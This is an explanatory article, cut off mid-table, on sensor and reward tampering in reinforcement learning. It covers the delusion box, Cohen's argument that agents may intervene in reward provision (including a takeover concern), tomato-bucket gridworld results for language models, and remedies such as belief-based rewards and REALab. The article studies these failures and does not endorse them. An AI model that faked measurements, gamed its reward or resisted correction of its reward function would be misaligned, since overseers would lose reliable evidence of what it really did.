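# Sensor and Measurement Tampering: When an Agent Alters What Is Measured Instead of What Is There

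## What it means to alter a measurement instead of the world

Sensor tampering and measurement tampering are behaviours in which an artificial agent changes the equipment or records that measure its work, so that they show a success that never happened. The subject is part of AI safety, which studies how AI systems cause unintended harm and how to prevent it. Most of its vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to behave in ways that earn a high score. People who set an agent a task want the score to reflect how well it did the task, but an agent with access to the scoring equipment can raise the score without doing the task. This differs from the more familiar problem of an agent exploiting a badly written rule.

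### Agents, rewards and what the sensors report

In reinforcement learning, the agent is the learner and decision-maker, and the environment is everything outside it. At each step, the agent receives some representation of the environment's state (how things stand at that moment) and picks an action. One step later, it receives a number called the reward and enters a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that maps situations to actions, and training adjusts it so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Many tasks break into separate runs called episodes, such as single plays of a game, and in the simplest case the agent learns to maximise the total reward over an episode. These definitions follow Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, particularly its opening chapter, *Introduction*.

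A later chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, counts a robot's motors and sensors as part of the environment, because the textbook's rule places anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily outside the agent. The reward computation is also outside the agent, because it defines the task and so "must be beyond [the agent's] ability to change arbitrarily". This is a condition on how to set up the problem. A programmer can usually guarantee it in a simulator, but for a robot in a kitchen, someone has to build the physical system to meet it.

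The simplest versions of the theory also compute the reward from the true state, which a physical robot cannot access directly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists this lack of access among the causes of reward hacking, which means collecting reward in ways the designer did not intend. In many tasks, the agent must bring the outside world into some condition that it can confirm only through imperfect perception. The paper's example is an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and can therefore earn it by closing its eyes. A reward based on an observation depends on both the state of the office and how the sensor reports it, and the robot may be able to change either.

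### A cup, a sink and a camera

Suppose a robot's task is to put a cup in a kitchen sink. It is impractical to write "the cup is in the sink" as a formula over pixels, so the engineers train a detector, a program that reads sensor data and reports whether the task was done. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a typical method. An operator steers the robot through the task by remote control and presses a button when it succeeds. Images from those moments are labeled 1 and all others 0, and a small neural network, called a success classifier, learns to tell them apart.

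*PAKT* (2026), which trains robots on assembly jobs such as inserting pegs and memory modules, converts the classifier's output into a reward with a simple cut-off. If $o_t$ is the camera image at step $t$ and $f(o_t)$ the score that the network gives it, then

$$r_t = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \mathrm{sigmoid}(f(o_t)) > 0.85, \quad \text{and } r_t = 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

where the sigmoid function squeezes any score into the range between 0 and 1. The formula mentions the image and never the peg.

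Suppose the kitchen robot has the same arrangement, and the program saves its result as a flag, a single value that the learning algorithm reads as the reward. The cup's position affects the light that enters the lens, the camera turns the light into an image, the classifier turns the image into a score, the cut-off turns the score into the flag, and the algorithm reads the flag. The sensing pathway is everything between the cup and the value the algorithm reads. At least four quite different behaviours end with the flag at 1.

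| What the robot does | What it changes | What still works as designed | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the cup in the sink | Where the cup is | The whole pathway | Doing the task |
| Holds the cup in mid-air so that, from the camera's angle, it appears to stand in the sink | Where objects in view are | The whole pathway | Fooling the detector |
| Tapes a photograph of a cup in a sink over the lens | How the image depends on the sink | Classifier, cut-off and flag | Sensor tampering |
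| Writes 1 into the flag | How the flag depends on the classifier's score | Camera and classifier | Reward-function tampering |

An agent fools a detector by reaching a situation that the detector misreads even though it is intact. In the best-known case, described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the detectors were people who watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one closer to the goal. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The camera worked properly, and the evaluators honestly reported what they saw. The researchers addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

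Sensor tampering changes how a sensor's output depends on the facts it should report. We can distinguish it from fooling a sensor by asking whether the image would change if the cup were moved. If the agent has fooled the camera with a cup in mid-air, the image would change, because the camera still records the kitchen. If the agent has put a photograph over the lens, the image would stay the same even if somebody carried the cup out of the house. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly the same example, comparing false observations to little pictures that an agent tapes to part of its camera lens. Its formal definition allows for harmless changes, such as a robot turning its head, by specifying an intended range of variation.

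Reward-function tampering means changing the program that turns sensor data into reward, or the process that updates that program. Lowering the cut-off from 0.85 to 0 would be a clear example, because every image would then count as a success. Overwriting the flag is a less clear example, because it changes only the program's output. Everitt and colleagues count interference with either the output or the source code as reward-function tampering. In *REALab*, a simulated world for studying tampering, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) argue that corrupting a function's output every time is equivalent to corrupting the function itself if the agent observes identical feedback at every step.

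The labels used in the literature overlap. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, divides reward hacking into reward gaming, where the agent exploits a misspecified reward function, and reward tampering, where it changes that function. Older work often calls reward tampering "wireheading", after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through electrodes. The 2021 paper adds that tampering with a reward function's input is a form of gaming, since the function receives false data and errs. This is reasonable, because the taped photograph does deceive the classifier, but "fooling" in the table's narrower sense covers only the cases where the sensing pathway is intact.

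### Why the equipment is within reach

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the underlying condition with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, and no part of him is inside it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She is made of the same kind of stuff as everything around her, and no fixed set of channels separates her from it. The paper calls agents like Emmy embedded. The standard theory of reinforcement learning describes agents like Alexei, but a robot in a kitchen is like Emmy.

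The same point applies to the measuring equipment. Amodei and colleagues observe that even a score as abstract as a board game's has to be computed somewhere, in a sensor or a set of transistors, and that an agent with a broad enough range of actions could in principle interfere there. Even Alexei's separation is less secure than it looks, because some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a particular sequence of ordinary moves run arbitrary code, which a capable player could use to set the score directly.

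An agent can also alter a measurement by changing the people who supply it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) points out that every task specification exists physically, as a function on a computer or as preferences in somebody's head. It gives the example of a system that manages traffic and earns reward when drivers are satisfied. The system can give drivers useful directions, or it can nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach. Both raise satisfaction, but the second does so by changing what they want.

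Taping over the lens and overwriting the flag are embedded behaviours in this sense, because the lens and the memory cell are ordinary parts of the world the robot acts in. The robot can fool the camera without being able to alter either one. It could still collect the reward by holding its cup in mid-air in front of the camera, even if the camera were sealed behind armoured glass and the flag were stored on a computer in another city.

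### What a better classifier could fix

Detectors make mistakes, and reinforcement learning is good at finding them. Much recent work uses off-the-shelf vision-language models, which take images or video together with text, to judge a robot's progress. *RoboReward* (2026) shows one such model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, giving 5 out of 5 to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel it was supposed to put it on. A policy trained on such scores can learn to repeat the behaviour that earned them. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy for a nut-assembly task was trained only on a model's judgments. Its predicted reward rose during training, but it never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) compares perceived with true success and finds that when general-purpose models such as GPT-5 supply the reward, robots also learn behaviour that raises the estimate of progress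 without solving the task.

In each of these cases the camera worked and nobody had touched the reward program, so the obvious place to intervene is the detector, and engineers have done so with some success. *VLAW* (2026) accepts a trajectory as successful only if its model gives the answer "yes" a probability above 0.8, and false positives fell markedly. For some tasks, the 2024 recipe for training classifiers adds examples of earlier mistakes to the training images. Every correction of this kind makes the detector harder to fool, but *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) warns that a policy can seek out states unlike any in the classifier's training data, and that only negative examples covering the entire space of states would rule this out in advance. In its own method, a person labels a modest number of new cases as training goes on.

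Now suppose the kitchen classifier correctly classifies every image an untouched camera could take. The robot tapes up a photograph that reproduces, pixel for pixel, what the camera would see with the cup in the sink. The classifier's score depends only on the image, so two identical images must receive the same score. More training data cannot help, because lowering the score for the photograph would also lower it for a real cup in the sink. With the overwritten flag, the classifier's quality matters even less, since its output never reaches the learning algorithm.

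If the distinction holds, a better classifier would reduce fooling but not either kind of tampering. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) concludes that ordinary reward hacking calls for better specification of the reward, whereas wireheading calls for systems in which the agent does not control its reward signal. A reply to *Specification gaming* on the forum LessWrong makes a similar point, that even a reward function that captured the task perfectly would have to be implemented, and the implementation would need protection from the agent.

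The argument is clearest when the photograph is flawless, but real tampering may be cruder. A classifier could learn to reject a picture with a visible edge of tape. A detector that also uses a second camera, or the previous minute of video, has evidence that a single frame lacks. Training also can't fix every case in which a detector is fooled. If a cup in mid-air produces exactly the same pixels as a cup in the sink, the detector needs another viewpoint to tell them apart. How far the distinction holds in these cases is a question for experiments, beginning with the delusion box, a thought experiment about an agent that controls its own observations.

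### Incentive and ability

Whether a robot would tamper depends on whether tampering is possible and, separately, on whether its training method or objective has a tampering incentive. A training method or objective has this incentive if it reinforces or favors tampering wherever tampering is possible.

Suppose the kitchen robot receives a reward of 1 at the end of an episode if the flag is set, and 0 otherwise. One policy tries to place the cup and succeeds in 80 per cent of episodes. Another tapes up the photograph and gets the flag in 95 per cent. Their expected returns are 0.80 and 0.95, so a method that raises expected return will favour the tape once the robot has come across it by chance. This gives the robot an incentive to tamper, which doesn't imply a wish to deceive, and the policy need not contain any concept of a camera. If the camera is then bolted behind glass, no available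 policy earns 0.95 by tampering, and the robot learns to place cups. The training method and its incentive are unchanged, but the robot has no means of acting on that incentive.

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental goal as something an agent has reason to bring about as a means to reward. The agent must be able to cause the event, and the event must raise the reward the agent observes. Tampering is no longer an instrumental goal if either condition is removed, and protective measures differ in which one they target. Kumar and colleagues note that robotics laboratories often keep the robot's work area physically apart from the machines that calculate rewards, which removes the robot's ability to tamper with them. Learning only from data gathered beforehand has a similar effect until the robot collects more. Separation is harder when the task requires contact with the agent's judge,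 as when an assistant has to talk to the person who rates it.

How well barriers to tampering work also depends on what the agent can do. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) argues that a physical agent with versatile actuators can usually find some way to damage or even reprogram itself, and that it is more likely to discover how as its general intelligence increases. For the same reason, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward function to work indefinitely, and they look for objectives that give the agent no advantage from tampering even when tampering is easy.

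A robot may also be able to move the camera without having an incentive to. Robots in training try random actions, so one may knock the camera sideways even if it gains nothing by doing so. A displaced camera is therefore weak evidence of an incentive, and an untouched camera shows little about the training method unless the robot could have reached it.

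## The delusion box: an agent that feeds its reward function false observations

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau worked out what theoretical agents would do with complete control over their own observations. They called the device that gives this control a delusion box. Every agent in the thought experiment can use the box, so whether it does depends on what it maximises.

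### What the box does

The box sits between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step, the agent sends out an ordinary action, which goes to the world, and a short program, which goes to the box. The world answers with an observation $o^e_t$, the box runs the agent's program $d_t$ on it, and the agent receives the result:

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

At the start, the program passes every observation through unchanged. The agent can keep this program or replace it with one that outputs anything. The photograph over the kitchen robot's lens is a crude delusion box whose program returns the same image whatever is in the sink.

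The agents are all variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learner. AIXI considers every computable world that fits its observations so far and gives simpler worlds more weight. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the history of actions and observations. No computer could run AIXI, but if such an ideal agent uses the box, the reason is that doing so has the highest expected utility, not that the agent is incompetent.

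For a reinforcement-learning agent, the reward is part of the observation, so the box can replace it with 1, the maximum. The agent has to weigh this against the chance that no box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box's existence and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects from honest work. Per step, trying the box is worth at least $P$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, which generously assumes a perfect reward in any world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

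$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that gets a reward of 0.8 without the delusion box switches to it once it is 83 per cent sure that the box works, and one that gets 0.5 switches at 67 per cent. Ring and Orseau assume that exploration has already made the agent sure enough to switch.

They reach the same conclusion for two other kinds of agent. A goal-seeking agent earns its utility once, when its observations show that it has reached a goal, so it programs the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. A prediction-seeking agent earns utility by guessing its next observation, so it programs a sequence regular enough to predict without error. Only a knowledge-seeking agent avoids the delusion box, because its utility rises as its observations rule out candidate worlds, and a sequence it wrote itself rules out very little.

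Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, points out that these arguments are not complete proofs, and that the knowledge-seeking agent's utility is too specialised for most of the work people want done. Dixon-Luinenburg (2020), in an entry on the forum LessWrong, credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with arguing, before the delusion box was proposed, that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

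When the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents use the box, they have to replace what the world sends them, so they can no longer see the world. The reinforcement-learning agent needs to overwrite only the reward and can keep the rest of its observations. This matters in the second half of the paper, where the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, the best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to keep its own code intact, because it collects the maximum reward for as long as its code survives and can still see threats coming.

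### How an agent could discover the box

A real agent would have to learn that its reward depends on the signal rather than the task. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne describe how it could learn this in their 2022 paper *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

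The set-up assumes that the right thing is already being measured. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the state of the world is. A camera films the display, a character-recognition program reads the image, and the agent receives the number as its reward. After some time, everything the agent has observed fits both the hypothesis that its reward equals the number on the display and the hypothesis that its reward equals the number in the camera's image, because the two numbers have always been the same.

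The agent can make the camera see a different number from the one on the display by holding a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera. The reward will then match the paper, because the reward signal comes from the camera. An agent that maximises reward therefore has reason to control what the camera sees, regardless of what the display shows. Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" because it suggests that a more careful specification would solve the problem. Here the specification was perfect, and the only weakness was that the agent could interfere with the physical delivery of the reward.

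The argument so far needs four assumptions:

- The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes paying for information that is worth the price.
- It does not start out regarding the display hypothesis as vastly more plausible than the camera hypothesis.
- The test is cheap.

A made-up example shows how these interact. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 per step, the agent gives up one step's reward to run the test, and it assigns the camera hypothesis a probability of 1 in 100. If that hypothesis is right, the paper adds 0.2 to the reward at every later step. The expected gain is 0.002 per step, so the test makes up for the lost 0.8 after 400 steps. An agent would therefore run the test if it plans thousands of steps ahead, but not if it counts only its next five rewards.

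Cohen gives cases where the assumptions fail. For a program that plays chess, "I get reward when I win" is much simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on Earth that evaluates chess games, so the program would never test the more complicated one. For short-sighted agents, the test isn't worth the reward they would give up. He has also worked on a pessimistic agent that judges each course of action by the worst prediction among its plausible models, so it would avoid untried actions, including the test.

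Cohen and Hutter wrote in The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. This conclusion depends on two further assumptions, that an agent with a rich enough range of actions could probably secure its reward against all human interference, and that a more capable agent would beat less capable opponents who tried to stop it. Tampering by itself requires neither assumption, since an agent can hold up a piece of paper without having power over anyone.

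One of Cohen's interviewers suggests training the agent out of it by putting paper in front of the camera a few times. Cohen imagines a button that marks those rewards as invalid, and replies that the camera hypothesis would still fit with a small amendment, that reward equals what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. Enough amendments might make the hypothesis so complicated that the agent would ignore it, which he considers worth investigating.

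Alex Turner's essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* raises a deeper objection. It argues that training uses reward to select among policies, so a trained policy need not represent reward at all, let alone pursue it. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet few people consciously try to maximise how many they leave. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about what to aim for, and it can interfere with that observation whether or not anyone calls it reward. He adds that evolution is slow and selects only on what happens in real lives, whereas a learning algorithm with a model of the world can also train a policy on simulated situations.

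Cohen's answer is convincing for agents that must keep learning their goal while they work. It is less convincing for a policy that learned one narrow job and receives no further feedback, because that policy would learn nothing from a test with a piece of paper. Training may still have reinforced tampering that such a policy discovered by accident.

### A formal definition and a small world

Ring and Orseau's box gives the agent unlimited control over its input, while a real agent usually has partial control, some of it harmless. Everitt and colleagues give a definition that covers this by adding a variable for the state of the sensor:

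$$O_t = O(S_t; \Theta_t).$$

Here $S_t$ holds the facts that matter to the task at time $t$, such as the position of the cup. $\Theta_t$ describes how those facts appear in the observation $O_t$, which depends on things like where the camera points and what covers its lens. The reward function takes $O_t$ as input, not $S_t$. Input tampering occurs when the agent pushes $\Theta_t$ outside the range the designer intended. In one of their examples, a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

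The worked example uses a gridworld, a board of square cells on which the agent moves one cell at a time. The board holds rocks and diamonds, which the agent pushes by walking into them. The agent's task is to bring diamonds to a goal area. It sees only four cells, up and to the right of its position. The reward function counts the diamonds in the most recent view of the goal area.

Two special cells alter the view. Each visit to one of them adds a fake diamond to a cell of the picture, and each visit to the other adds a fake rock. The fakes follow the agent around like pictures stuck to its lens. An attempt to add a fifth one clears them all. The board has one real diamond, so the two policies compare as follows when all four visible cells lie in the goal area:

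| | Honest policy | Tampering policy |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent does | Steps up, then right, pushing the diamond into the goal area | Adds four fake diamonds, then walks to the goal area |
| Real diamonds in the goal area | 1 | 0 |
| Diamonds in view | 1 | 4 |
| Observed reward per step | 1 | 4 |
| Intended reward per step | 1 | 0 |

Tampering here increases the agent's reward and also removes its reason to do the task. Once all four visible cells show a diamond, pushing the real diamond into the goal area earns no extra reward.

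Faking observations can also handicap the agent, because it shares one view with the reward function and a covered lens hides the board from both. Everitt and colleagues note that this weakens the incentive to fake observations when the agent needs to see to keep earning reward. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can cover that one and still see where it is going. The kitchen robot could do this if a fixed camera above the sink fed the classifier while a separate camera guided the arm.

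### What a causal diagram can rule out

To find such incentives without working through every policy, Everitt and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamond shapes for rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from one item to another means that the first can affect the second. In the diagram for input tampering, the agent's first action $A_1$ can reach the next reward $R_2$ by two routes:

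$$A_1 \rightarrow S_2 \rightarrow O_2 \rightarrow R_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_1 \rightarrow \Theta_2 \rightarrow O_2 \rightarrow R_2.$$

The agent can change its observation honestly through $S_2$, by changing the facts, or it can act through $\Theta_2$ and change only how the facts appear.

The diagram can rule out an incentive to tamper with $\Theta$ as a means to reward. If no chain of arrows led from an action through $\Theta$ to a reward, changing $\Theta$ could not raise the reward, whatever the numbers in the problem were. The agent would then have no such incentive, however capable it became.

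The diagram cannot prove that an incentive exists, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible. A reward function that pays 1 for every possible observation has the same diagram and gives the agent nothing to gain by tampering. The same is true if the action can alter the sensor only in ways that lower the reward. So Everitt and colleagues claim only that a standard reinforcement-learning agent *may* have an incentive to tamper with its input. In the gridworld, the agent does have this incentive, because its reward is 4 if it tampers and 1 if it doesn't.

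The negative result also depends on the diagram being accurate. Each missing arrow is an assumption about the physical world. If an engineer forgets that a robot can reach its own camera, the diagram will wrongly rule out tampering.

### Where the intended range ends

The definition places tampering in the link between facts and observation, so it has to specify which facts. If it used the complete state of the kitchen, the photograph in front of the lens would not count as tampering, because the photograph is part of that state and the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. But the photograph does change the relation between the image and the cup. Everitt and colleagues therefore define tampering by the task-relevant facts alone, and ask what would happen to the observation if someone intervened on one of those facts. In the kitchen, that means moving the cup to see whether the image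 changes.

The test is clear for the photograph but less clear in other cases. Suppose the robot holds a cup to the camera so that its arm completely hides the sink. Somebody could now add a cup to the sink or remove one without changing the image. By the test, the arm has the same effect as the photograph, although the robot has attached nothing to the camera. A designer who expects the arm to cross the camera's view during normal work has to allow for this in the intended range, and the same behaviour then counts as fooling the detector.

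Turning the camera is harmless for most robots and belongs in the range. But the office-cleaning robot, which is rewarded for seeing no mess, can collect its reward by turning towards a clean wall. The same movement is ordinary gaming of a bad reward function if the range permits any direction, but tampering if the range requires the floor to stay in view.

The line between tampering and fooling depends partly on the designer's intentions, and Everitt and colleagues accept this when they class input tampering as a kind of gaming. The practical difference is clearer, because once the observation no longer depends on the cup, a better detector can at most notice that something is blocking the view and withhold the reward.

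### Tomatoes under a bucket

DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a gridworld that is a good test of the definition. An agent in a small garden waters tomatoes by walking onto their cells. At each step, every watered tomato has a 3 per cent chance of drying out. The agent's reward is the number of tomatoes that appear watered. One cell contains a bucket, and while the agent stands there with the bucket over its head, all the tomatoes appear watered. A separate score, which the agent never sees, counts the tomatoes that really are watered.

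In the definition's terms, $S$ records which tomatoes are wet and $\Theta$ records whether the bucket is on. With the bucket on, a tomato can dry out without changing the agent's observations, so using the bucket is input tampering if the designer meant the observations to track the plants. Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to alter their observations instead of watering the plants.

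The paper asks whether this test is fair, and how the agent could know that the special cell holds a bucket rather than a device such as a sprinkler that waters every plant at once. The sprinkler would change $S$ and the bucket changes $\Theta$, but while the agent stands in the cell, both give it the same view and reward. The definition classifies the behaviour from the designer's point of view, and an agent that learns only from its current reward cannot make that distinction.

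An agent with a memory can still use its observations over time to distinguish the bucket from a working sprinkler, even though it can't do so from the reward at each step. If it stays under the bucket for 50 steps, each plant that was wet at the start has only a $0.97^{50}$, or 22 per cent, chance of still being wet. When the agent steps out, most of the garden looks dry, whereas it would look wet after 50 steps of a working sprinkler.

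Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave a text version of the garden to language models that had not been trained on it. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed score of 13.26 and a hidden score of 3.41, and GPT-4.1-mini averaged 10.72 and 3.64. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. The gaps are consistent with the models using the bucket, but they are weak evidence that the models preferred it to watering. The prompts gave only the grid, the agent's identity and the available moves, so the models had to guess that the tomatoes were supposed to be watered.

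In a different gridworld, a boat race, the researchers tested the effect of not telling the model its task. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, although the related Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached 48.42 without that instruction. They did not report the same comparison for the garden.

### Judging the whole history

The standard remedy for reward-function tampering does not help with false observations. In that remedy, which Everitt and colleagues call current-reward-function optimisation and trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, the agent uses the reward function it has now to score every future it considers. If $k$ is the present step and $\Theta^R_k$ the present reward function, the agent maximises

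$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta^R_k) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta^R_t).$$

An agent that scores future outcomes with its present reward function gains nothing by installing a more generous one tomorrow. One version of this agent still has reason to protect its present function from correction by its user, since a new function would change how it acts later. Another version plans as if its present function will stay in place, so it has no reason to resist or cause corrections. Neither version is protected against the tape, because the present function still gives the point when the agent sees a photograph of a cup in a sink. Ring and Orseau likewise observed that Schmidhuber's self-rewriting program, the Gödel machine, would still use the delusion box.

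One answer is to use a history-based reward function, which receives every observation and action so far, not just the latest image. In the kitchen, it would have the motor commands that carried the photograph to the lens and the images from just before the view changed. Everitt and colleagues prove that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, then a history-based reward function exists that avoids input tampering. The function can check whether the agent has followed that policy at every step, and give reward only if it has. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, it would reward an agent that steps up, steps right and then stops.

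The proof also shows the weakness of the result, because an engineer who already knows the correct sequence of moves can program the robot to carry them out without reinforcement learning. A useful reward function has to reward success by routes that nobody planned, and the theorem doesn't show how to build one. In the garden, a designer could withhold reward for any step spent in the bucket cell, but only after learning that the bucket was there, and Leike and colleagues stipulate that the designer did not plan for it.

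In a random or unfamiliar world, a reliable policy will usually exist only if the observations reveal something about the task. The remedy also cannot stop an agent from replacing the reward function, because the old function no longer determines the reward once a new one is in place. To prevent this, a designer would have to combine it with another remedy, such as current-reward-function optimisation.

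### Rewarding what the agent believes

Hibbard proposed a different remedy in response to the delusion box, and he took the idea from his own dogs. He could not see them as he wrote, but he believed they were in the kitchen, resting and reasonably happy. He cared about the dogs' state rather than his view of them, so he had no wish to fool himself about how they were. Watching a film filled his senses with false scenes but did not change what he believed about his home.

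His agent works in two stages. It first infers a model of the world from its history $h$ of actions and observations, choosing the program $q$ that best explains the history, with a preference for short programs. It then computes utility from the hidden states $z$ that the model describes, weighting each possibility by its probability:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z).$$

Suppose the agent in the garden has a utility that counts wet tomatoes and has learned that the bucket changes only what it sees. Under the bucket, it still sees every plant as watered, but its model predicts that they are drying. For each plant that was wet at the start, expected utility falls to 0.74 after ten steps and to 0.22 after fifty, while a reward based on what the agent sees would stay at 1. The agent therefore gains by leaving the bucket and watering the plants.

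Such an agent should not expect to gain from deceiving itself, because if it updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, its later belief, averaged over everything it might observe, equals its present prediction of the facts. The kitchen robot scored 0.95 with tape and 0.80 for honest work when its reward came from the flag. If its reward is instead its own probability that the cup is in the sink, it expects 0.80 from honest work and about 0 from tape, because it knows when it picks up the tape that taping won't move the cup.

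This protection depends on how the reward uses the probability. Suppose the engineers keep the old cut-off and give a reward of 1 whenever the robot is more than 85 per cent sure. A robot that is 90 per cent sure gets the full reward if it does nothing. If it looks into the sink, it will find no cup one time in ten and lose the reward. The robot therefore has a reason to avoid looking, which is a mild form of the behaviour the method is meant to prevent.

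The agent also needs a good model. Hibbard describes letting it explore first, under a utility function that rewards learning, before it switches to the model-based one. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he answers the worry that the model may be wrong. He writes that an agent with a bad model will fail in much simpler ways than by deluding itself, as a man would if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer. This is a fair reply about gross errors, which would show up early, but it is weaker against a small error in the model of the camera, which might cause no trouble in ordinary work and appear only when the agent tampers.

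Even a large amount of data may not correct such an error. What the agent sees from the bucket would also fit a stranger garden, where the special cell really does water every plant and leaving it dries most of them at once. Hibbard's preference for short programs favours the ordinary explanation if its program is shorter, but whether it is shorter is an assumption about the world. He says that the approach will not work in arbitrary environments and that he demonstrates it with examples, without a general proof. Yampolskiy surveyed the literature in 2013 in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* and still considered wireheading unsolved for self-improving systems above a certain level of capability.

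### The difficulty of reading beliefs

The utility function has to be connected to the agent's model. In chess, a programmer can write both, because the rules are known in advance. A physical agent learns its model after the programmer has finished, so the programmer cannot identify the part that represents cups, for example. Hibbard suggests supplying specifications, such as descriptions, images and sounds, for the agent to match to structures in its learned model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching.

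In a modern system, the model is likely to be a neural network and its beliefs a long list of numbers. Everitt and colleagues give a simple example of the problem this can cause, in which one model represents 90 per cent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) and another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for one model would encourage the opposite behaviour in an agent that used the other. Further training can change the representation in this way, so an agent that foresees the change has reason to keep its model as it is or to make sure the reward function changes with it. An agent that ignores future changes to its model has no such reason.

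They conclude that belief-based reward solves input tampering only if the reward function can accurately determine from the agent's beliefs whether the task is done. Otherwise, the agent can collect reward by entering belief states that look like success. The engineers have replaced a detector that takes images as input with one that takes beliefs, and the new detector can also make mistakes. Its advantage is that when tape over the lens cuts the image's connection to the cup, a good model can still represent an empty sink behind the tape.

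That requires training that makes the model keep track of the sink. A network that learns by predicting its next observations will represent a hidden fact only if the fact might affect some later observation. The rocks-and-diamonds world meets this condition because a fifth fake clears the lens and shows where the real diamond is. If the pictures could never come off the lens, the diamond's position would not affect any later observation, and the model could stop tracking it without predicting any worse.

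Even when the model does represent the facts, an engineer has to find where. The obvious method is to run the robot normally, record the model's internal state, and label each recording by whether the cup was in the sink. A detector trained on those labels might learn to read either what the model represents about the sink or what it expects the camera to show. This is the ambiguity between Cohen's display and his camera, now inside the agent, and it is the central difficulty in research on reading a model's knowledge of the facts. The two readings agree in every untampered run. They differ when the robot tapes over the lens, and a detector that learned to read the expected image will then report a cup in the sink.

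## REALab: a simulated world where the reward is stored in movable blocks

The agent in the tomato garden can put a bucket over its head, but it can't interfere with how its reward is delivered, because the program computes the number and passes it straight to the learning algorithm. REALab, a three-dimensional simulated world that DeepMind researchers described in November 2020, doesn't have this protection. Its reward is the distance between two blocks in the room, and the agent can push, carry or throw both of them.

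### The secure feedback assumption

In a typical simulator, the code that computes the reward runs outside the simulated world, so the agent cannot change it. Kumar and colleagues call this the secure feedback assumption and built REALab without it.

The standard mathematics is built on the same assumption. A Markov decision process, the usual model of reinforcement learning, consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward function. Because the reward function is part of the problem's definition, every number it returns is correct. If an engineer models the kitchen robot this way and includes the overwritten flag, the state with that flag has a high reward, and a robot that reaches it has solved the problem. In an announcement of the work on the forum LessWrong, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues say that, for this reason, people who remark "but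 the agent maximized its given reward function" are typically assuming the wrong framing.

### How feedback reaches the agent

In REALab, feedback passes through physical parts of the simulated room instead of a reward channel, and the agent can disturb these parts like anything else there. The main part is the register, an object that stores a value as a physical property such as a distance. Meters measure the simulated world, and feedback providers supply the values that the agent learns from.

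The platform also separates two jobs that one person often does in ordinary research. The environment designer builds the room and the task, and defines the score researchers ultimately use to judge the agent. The agent designer picks the learning algorithm and writes the feedback function, which sets the value that goes into the feedback register at each step. The agent designer can put any value into the register but can't guarantee that the agent will read the same value back.

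### Two blocks and a number

The experiments use a register made of a base block and an offset block. Its value is the difference between their positions along a line:

$$\text{value} = x_{\text{offset}} - x_{\text{base}}.$$

Suppose the base block starts at position 0, and the feedback function stores a value by moving the offset block to the position with that number. The agent then moves, and reads the register afterwards. Six steps might go like this:

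| Step | What the agent does | True feedback | Base block | Offset block | Observed feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eats a small apple worth 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Pushes the offset block to 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | Stands still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
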